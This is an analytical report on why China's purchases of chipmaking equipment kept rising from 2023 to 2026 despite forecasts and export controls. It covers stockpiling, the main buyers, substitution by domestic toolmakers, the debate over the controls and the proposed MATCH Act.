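SEMI has expected Chinese purchases to weaken in every year since 2024. The forecasts below for December 2023, December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 come from SEMI. The November 2024 figure comes from TrendForce's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Spending Likely to Drop below USD 40 Billion* (2024), and the March 2025 figures come from SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Investment Expected to Reach $110 Billion in 2025* (2025).

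| Forecast made | Expected for China | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "Mild contraction" in 2024 | Up 35% |
| November 2024 | Below $40bn in 2025 | $49.3bn |
| December 2024 | Contraction in 2025 | Down 0.5% |
| March 2025 | Fab equipment down 24% to $38bn in 2025, then $36bn in 2026 | All equipment down 0.5% in 2025 |
| July 2025 | Decline from 2024's $49.5bn | Down 0.5% |
| December 2025 | Gradual decline from 2026 | Up 6% in the first half of 2026 |
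| July 2026 | Slower growth in 2026 | Year not yet complete |

The March 2025 forecast covers only equipment for front-end factories and comes from a different SEMI database, so the comparison in that row is only approximate. Other forecasters also expected a fall. SemiMedia (2025) reported a predicted 6% decline to $38 billion, based on another measure, and attributed it to export controls and excess capacity.

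In both 2023 and 2024, SEMI reasoned that China would cut back after heavy investment. A slump would follow if buyers had pulled forward a large part of their 2025 purchases, or if a single round of factory building was ending. The slump did not happen, which counts against both explanations.

In the first half of 2025, just after the December 2024 rules, China's billings were 13% below their half-year average for 2024. In the second half they were 12% above it, which made up nearly all of the shortfall. Fuller describes a similar drop and recovery after October 2022, so a new rule may depress sales until suppliers and customers work out what it allows. But the first half of 2026 was also weaker than the half-year before it, so the pattern could be seasonal.

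China's total purchases of chipmaking equipment, including Chinese-made tools, appear to have grown in 2025. Chinese-made tools rose from about 25% of those installed at factories in China to about 35% in 2025, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. SEMI's survey misses some of these tools, so its measure of China's purchases should have fallen if total purchases had stayed flat, but it barely changed.

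SEMI's December 2025 forecast that China's equipment purchases would fall in 2026 could still prove correct. China bought $22.9 billion of equipment in the first half, so the annual total will fall if second-half purchases are more than about 5% below those in the second half of 2025.

### Could fear have kept early buying going?

Purchases should slump after early buying only once buyers stop buying early. If they expect new controls every year, they might keep bringing purchases forward and so keep delaying the slump. A rush to buy before new controls could therefore still explain the surge, but a steady fear of controls would not be enough on its own.

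Suppose China's chipmakers need $30 billion of machines a year and decide to stay one year ahead of their plans. They spend $60 billion in the year they build up that lead, then return to $30 billion a year, and spend less only when they let the lead run down. A constant level of fear therefore raises purchases for only one year. To keep purchases high for three years, buyers would have to get further ahead every year.

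From 2023 to 2025, China bought about $50 billion more equipment than it would have at its 2022 pace. If all of the extra equipment had been bought early, China's factories would have ended 2025 about 21 months ahead of plan. That is an upper limit, because 2022 was a year of shortages and new controls, and purchases would probably have grown in any case. Fear could plausibly account for some of the $50 billion, but a whole industry would find it hard to finance a 21-month lead and even harder to hide one.

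Early buying would be harder to detect if chipmakers had built whole factories ahead of schedule, because the machines would be installed and running rather than sitting in warehouses. The signs would instead be idle capacity, falling chip prices and fewer new projects a few years later. SMIC's oversupply warning is consistent with this, but a chipmaker that had merely misjudged demand might have issued the same warning.

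Chipmakers' accounts would provide better evidence of whether they were stockpiling. Companies begin to depreciate a machine when it is ready for use, so a growing stock of equipment that they own but don't depreciate would point to stockpiling or slow construction. Monthly customs data could show whether imports of machines at risk of restriction rose faster than imports of machines that no government had discussed restricting. A credible promise of no new controls would be a stronger test, because companies buying early to avoid controls would then cut their purchases, while those that were simply expanding would keep buying. Suppliers may already have much of the answer, since their records should show when each Chinese customer ordered a machine, received it and switched it on.

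## Who bought the machines, and what the purchases mean for export controls

State-owned chipmakers bought most of the machines, judging by the suppliers' data in the House committee's study. The few companies that make advanced chips, or are trying to, matter most for the controls. They buy much the same equipment as other chipmakers, so it is hard to tell how much the surge helped China's advanced production.

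### The main buyers

The main Chinese buyers include the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the DRAM maker CXMT, and YMTC. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives some of the sums behind their expansion. Each sum is for a plant or an investment, so adding them up does not give annual spending on machines. The Big Fund is the Chinese state's main investment fund for chips.

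| Company | Published sum |
|---|---|
| SMIC | $7.6bn for a new plant |
| Hua Hong | Almost $2bn from the Big Fund and a Wuxi investor for a mature-chip plant (January 2023) |
| YMTC | $7.1bn from state-backed investors |
| CXMT | $2bn from the Big Fund for a third of a related memory maker (October 2023) |

Factories linked to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, are a newer group of buyers. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that these factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign wafer fabrication equipment (WFE) in 2024, which would together make them the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate comes from a single research firm, SemiAnalysis, and was made with two months of the year left. It also depends on which factories count as Huawei's, since many belong to legally separate companies.

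If the estimate is right, Huawei-linked factories account for about a third of the growth in China's billings between 2022 and 2024. They bought almost nothing in 2022 and, by the same estimate, about $5.7 billion in 2023. Most of their contribution to growth therefore came in the first year of the surge, and other buyers must have driven most of the growth in 2024.

YMTC's purchases probably fell. Lam's finance chief said in 2024 that its flash memory customer in China, perhaps its largest customer, "went away in '23" because of the controls, and that Lam's growth since then had involved almost no Chinese flash makers. By 2026, expansion at YMTC and CXMT was generating significant demand for etching, deposition and polishing machines, according to the market research firm Yole Group.

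The Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC cannot have driven the surge, because foreign-owned plants and private Chinese companies together accounted for at most 31% of the five big suppliers' China revenue in 2024.

### How much of the equipment is running

Some of the machines were probably still in storage in 2024. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, expected Chinese purchases to fall that summer because buyers were struggling to "digest" what they had. A Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS concludes that many machines were awaiting installation. Suppliers are well placed to know this because their engineers install the machines. However, the drop in purchases they expected did not come in 2025.

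Wafer capacity is a better test than executives' remarks of whether buyers are stockpiling machines. Capacity is the number of wafers that a factory's installed machines can process in a month, so machines in storage are not counted. If purchases rise and capacity does not follow within a year or two, machines are piling up. Utilisation, the proportion of capacity in use, shows only how busy the installed machines are. A low rate suggests that factories lack orders.

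China's extra purchases are large enough for this test to work. The roughly $50 billion of extra equipment it bought from 2023 to 2025 would equip at least six plants like SMIC's $7.6 billion one. If half of that equipment were in storage, China's capacity would be short by more than three such plants.

Machines can also sit unused for reasons other than stockpiling. In February 2023 SMIC warned that mass production at its new plant might start one or two quarters late because it was struggling to get key equipment. A production line needs every type of machine, so one missing type can leave all the others idle.

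Export figures are a poor measure of capacity. The value of China's chip exports doubled in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). But the average price per chip rose by 96%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%.

### Why mature and advanced production are hard to separate

Only some of an advanced chip's layers have the finest features, and factories can make the rest with the machines they use for mature chips. Even the finest layers don't always need the newest lithography, because a factory can expose a layer several times with an older DUV machine. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips this way. Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, said in 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the same equipment. The extra steps raise costs and tend to lower the yield,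 the share of chips that work.

The layout of the factories adds to the uncertainty. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The US restricts one building because it makes advanced chips, while the other can import most machines because it officially makes mature ones. In another case, a Huawei-linked company that can buy almost any foreign machine was building across the street from a restricted maker of advanced chips. Buyers can also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and move it later.

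None of this proves that a particular machine changed use. A track between two buildings shows that sharing is easy, but is little evidence of how often it happens. SMIC's warning of oversupply in mature chips suggests that many machines did go where the buyers said they would.

Even the definition of a restricted chip has changed. CXMT's 18-nanometre DRAM fell under the October 2022 rules. In 2023 the US changed how it measures the spacing of memory cells, which put the same process just outside the limit, according to Patel and colleagues. They say Applied Materials has earned more than $3 billion from CXMT.

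### Why a stock of machines does not last

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and fix faults. For example, engineers have to replace the laser light source in a DUV lithography machine when it wears out. A stockpile of machines therefore supports some years of production at best, and how many depends on parts and skills as much as on the machines.

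ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines in China's advanced factories would all stop within a year without foreign help. Patel and colleagues argue that a US ban on anything with American content could leave existing factories "inoperable within six months".

Those estimates seem to understate China's ability to cope. The service engineers are mostly Chinese employees or contractors, as ChinaTalk points out, and the factories could hire them directly. US rules have also barred American suppliers from servicing China's advanced factories since October 2022, yet SMIC still produced a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023. But ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep servicing their machines, so China has not yet had to manage without all its foreign suppliers at once.

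Parts would be a bigger problem than labour. The lasers for ASML's machines come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements. China could eventually replace worn-out etching and deposition machines with its own, with some loss of speed, but it has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

### How far Chinese machines have replaced imports

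Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35% of installed machines in 2025, up from about 25%, but only 23% of spending. The gap exists mainly because one lithography machine can cost as much as many cleaning or etching machines, and China imports nearly all of its lithography equipment.

The 35% is described as a share of all the machines in the factories, which is hard to reconcile with such a fast rise. If the total number of machines grew by a quarter in 2025, three-quarters of the new ones would have had to be Chinese to lift the Chinese share from 25% to 35%. Since Chinese machines accounted for only 23% of the spending, they would have cost about a tenth as much as imported ones. The figures make more sense if 35% is the share of machines installed during 2025, which is one way to read Wang's wording. Chinese machines would then have cost a little over half as much as imported ones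 on average.

Timing could widen the gap further. Purchases are counted before machines are installed, so if factories stored some imported machines but installed Chinese ones immediately, Chinese machines would make up a larger share of installations than of spending.

Other estimates also point to rapid growth from a low base. CSIS's *True Impact* puts Chinese companies' share of equipment sales in China at 9.6% in 2023 and mentions another estimate of 15%. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier.

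The growth has been uneven across types of machine. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives Chinese suppliers' shares of the world market in 2025. The right-hand column roughly converts these to shares of China's purchases, assuming that Chinese suppliers sold only in China and that China bought 40% of each type.

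| Type of machine | World share, 2025 | Approximate share in China |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing (CMP) | 12.6% | 32% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 26% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 25% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Including lithography would bring the average nearer 20%, so 23% of spending is plausible but perhaps a little high. Chinese suppliers' largest gain in world share in 2025 was in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Their share of that market rose 2.8 percentage points, after falling over the previous five years. Their share rose 2.4 points in deposition equipment and fell in every major category of test, assembly and packaging equipment.

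Lower prices help explain the gains. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve. 张 reports that the gross margin at Naura, the largest, fell from 41.4% to 39.4% in the first nine months of the year, partly because it gave large customers discounts to win market share.

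### The case that the controls were too narrow

Patel and colleagues conclude from the surge that China could buy most of what it wanted despite the controls. They argue that listing factories one by one cannot work when a new company can open next door, and that governments should assume any machine in China can reach any factory. American suppliers could also get around some rules by shipping from plants abroad. Lam, for example, could not export a certain etching chamber from the US to China but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans were involved.

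Differences between allies' rules widened the gaps in export controls. *Balancing the Ledger* notes that Japan requires licences for 23 types of technology but has no equivalent of the US Entity List, and that Dutch rules cover only a few products. In 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more than five times as much to companies already on a US restriction list as the three American firms did.

Total purchases are arguably the wrong measure of the controls' success. US policy has allowed sales of older equipment to China for decades, and *True Impact* finds that the controls probably changed what kinds of machine China bought but not its overall demand. On this view, a boom in purchases for mature chips does not mean the controls failed. China's advanced production also remained limited. Patel and colleagues themselves put SMIC about five years behind TSMC in 2024 and report rumours of poor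 yields on its large chips.

This reply is convincing about the overall total but weaker about the advanced factories. If Huawei-linked companies bought $7.3 billion of foreign machines in a year, much of that equipment went to the kind of buyer the controls targeted. Patel and colleagues say American firms supplied more than half of what Huawei and its partners imported, yet by the House committee's count those firms sold far less than that to companies already under restriction in 2024. The most likely explanation is that many of the factories were not yet on the list.

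### The case that tighter controls backfire

Opponents of tighter controls argue that suppliers lose revenue they need for research while Chinese competitors gain customers. *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing market share could eventually undermine American firms. An article in American Affairs (2026) argues that the controls have made replacing foreign equipment Beijing's top industrial priority.

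So far the suppliers' losses have been modest. *True Impact* finds that the three American firms' China revenue grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of machines shipped directly from the US in 2025, 34% less than in 2024. But that figure excludes machines that American firms ship from Asia, and Lam alone earned more than $2 billion in China in a single quarter of 2026. Suppliers can also sell elsewhere when demand is strong. Applied Materials' finance chief said in 2023 that machines barred from China would go to factories in other countries.

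State support for Chinese toolmakers began long before the controls. *True Impact* traces it to a 2006 plan for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for domestic machines, including immersion lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. In 2015 the Big Fund invested in AMEC, which makes etching machines, and in 2021 Naura received $1.3 billion in state support. Research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew quickly before and after 2022. China also came to dominate solar manufacturing equipment, where the US had no export controls.

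That evidence shows that China would have built a toolmaking industry anyway, though perhaps more slowly. CSIS describes a turning point in 2018, when the US cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. The following year YMTC began to replace its American suppliers because it feared controls, although no significant ones yet applied to it. More than 800 people worked on the project.

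The CSIS study also predates the jump in installed Chinese machines in 2025. Tighter US rules in December 2024 may have contributed to that jump, as may a worldwide equipment shortage. CSIS also suggests that stockpiling imported machines may have temporarily held back sales of Chinese ones, in which case some of the 2025 growth was a delayed recovery.

Differences between machine types suggest that technical difficulty is the main influence on how fast Chinese suppliers catch up. They have gained most in etching and deposition, and have barely any share in lithography, where the controls are among the strictest. Continued sales of foreign machines can also help them. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese factories running the same experiments on domestic and foreign machines side by side, so that the domestic supplier can learn from the comparison.

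### The MATCH Act

The argument now centres on the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would require US officials to list both the machines that no Chinese company makes in volume at the market leader's standard and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Officials would then press allied governments to ban sales of the listed machines anywhere in China and to require licences for servicing equipment at the listed factories.

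If an ally missed the deadline, the US would apply its own controls to that country's machines. It would claim authority over machines with any American content at all, whereas the usual threshold in 2024 was 25%.

The table compares the House committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with the version senators introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

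| | House committee | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | The same three, Hua Hong and Huawei |
| Existing foreign-owned plants | Exempt from the countrywide ban | Exempt from the countrywide ban |

The House version also counts Chinese toolmakers as listed factories, so they would lose access to foreign parts. ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost impossible to change once they are law, but the House version would expire after five years.

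ASML argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Dassen, said in October 2026 that it would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML also has money at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, most of what ASML expects to earn in China this year.

Dassen's warning is more persuasive about the long run than about the next few years. Chinese lithography makers have 0.2% of the world market, so a ban would hurt Chinese factories well before domestic machines could replace ASML's. But a ban would also give those makers a captive market. One Chinese industry figure Zhang quotes expects those makers to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

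The Dutch government has rejected the bill too. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the work to resume, and the US withdrew its sanctions within months. ChinaTalk describes the comparison as imperfect because the US has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan over chip equipment for years.

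The bill could also set off another rush to buy. With extensions, allies would have up to 10 months to comply under the House version and 8 under the Senate's, compared with about six months' warning before the Dutch cut-off in January 2024. Both versions require officials who want an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. ASML's limited capacity would restrict how many extra machines China could get in that time.

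The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in the spring, and in July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act appears to have been one of them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. The three bills are probably the same measures as in July, although the December reports concentrate on sales of AI chips. Congress had yet to publish the final text and vote on it.
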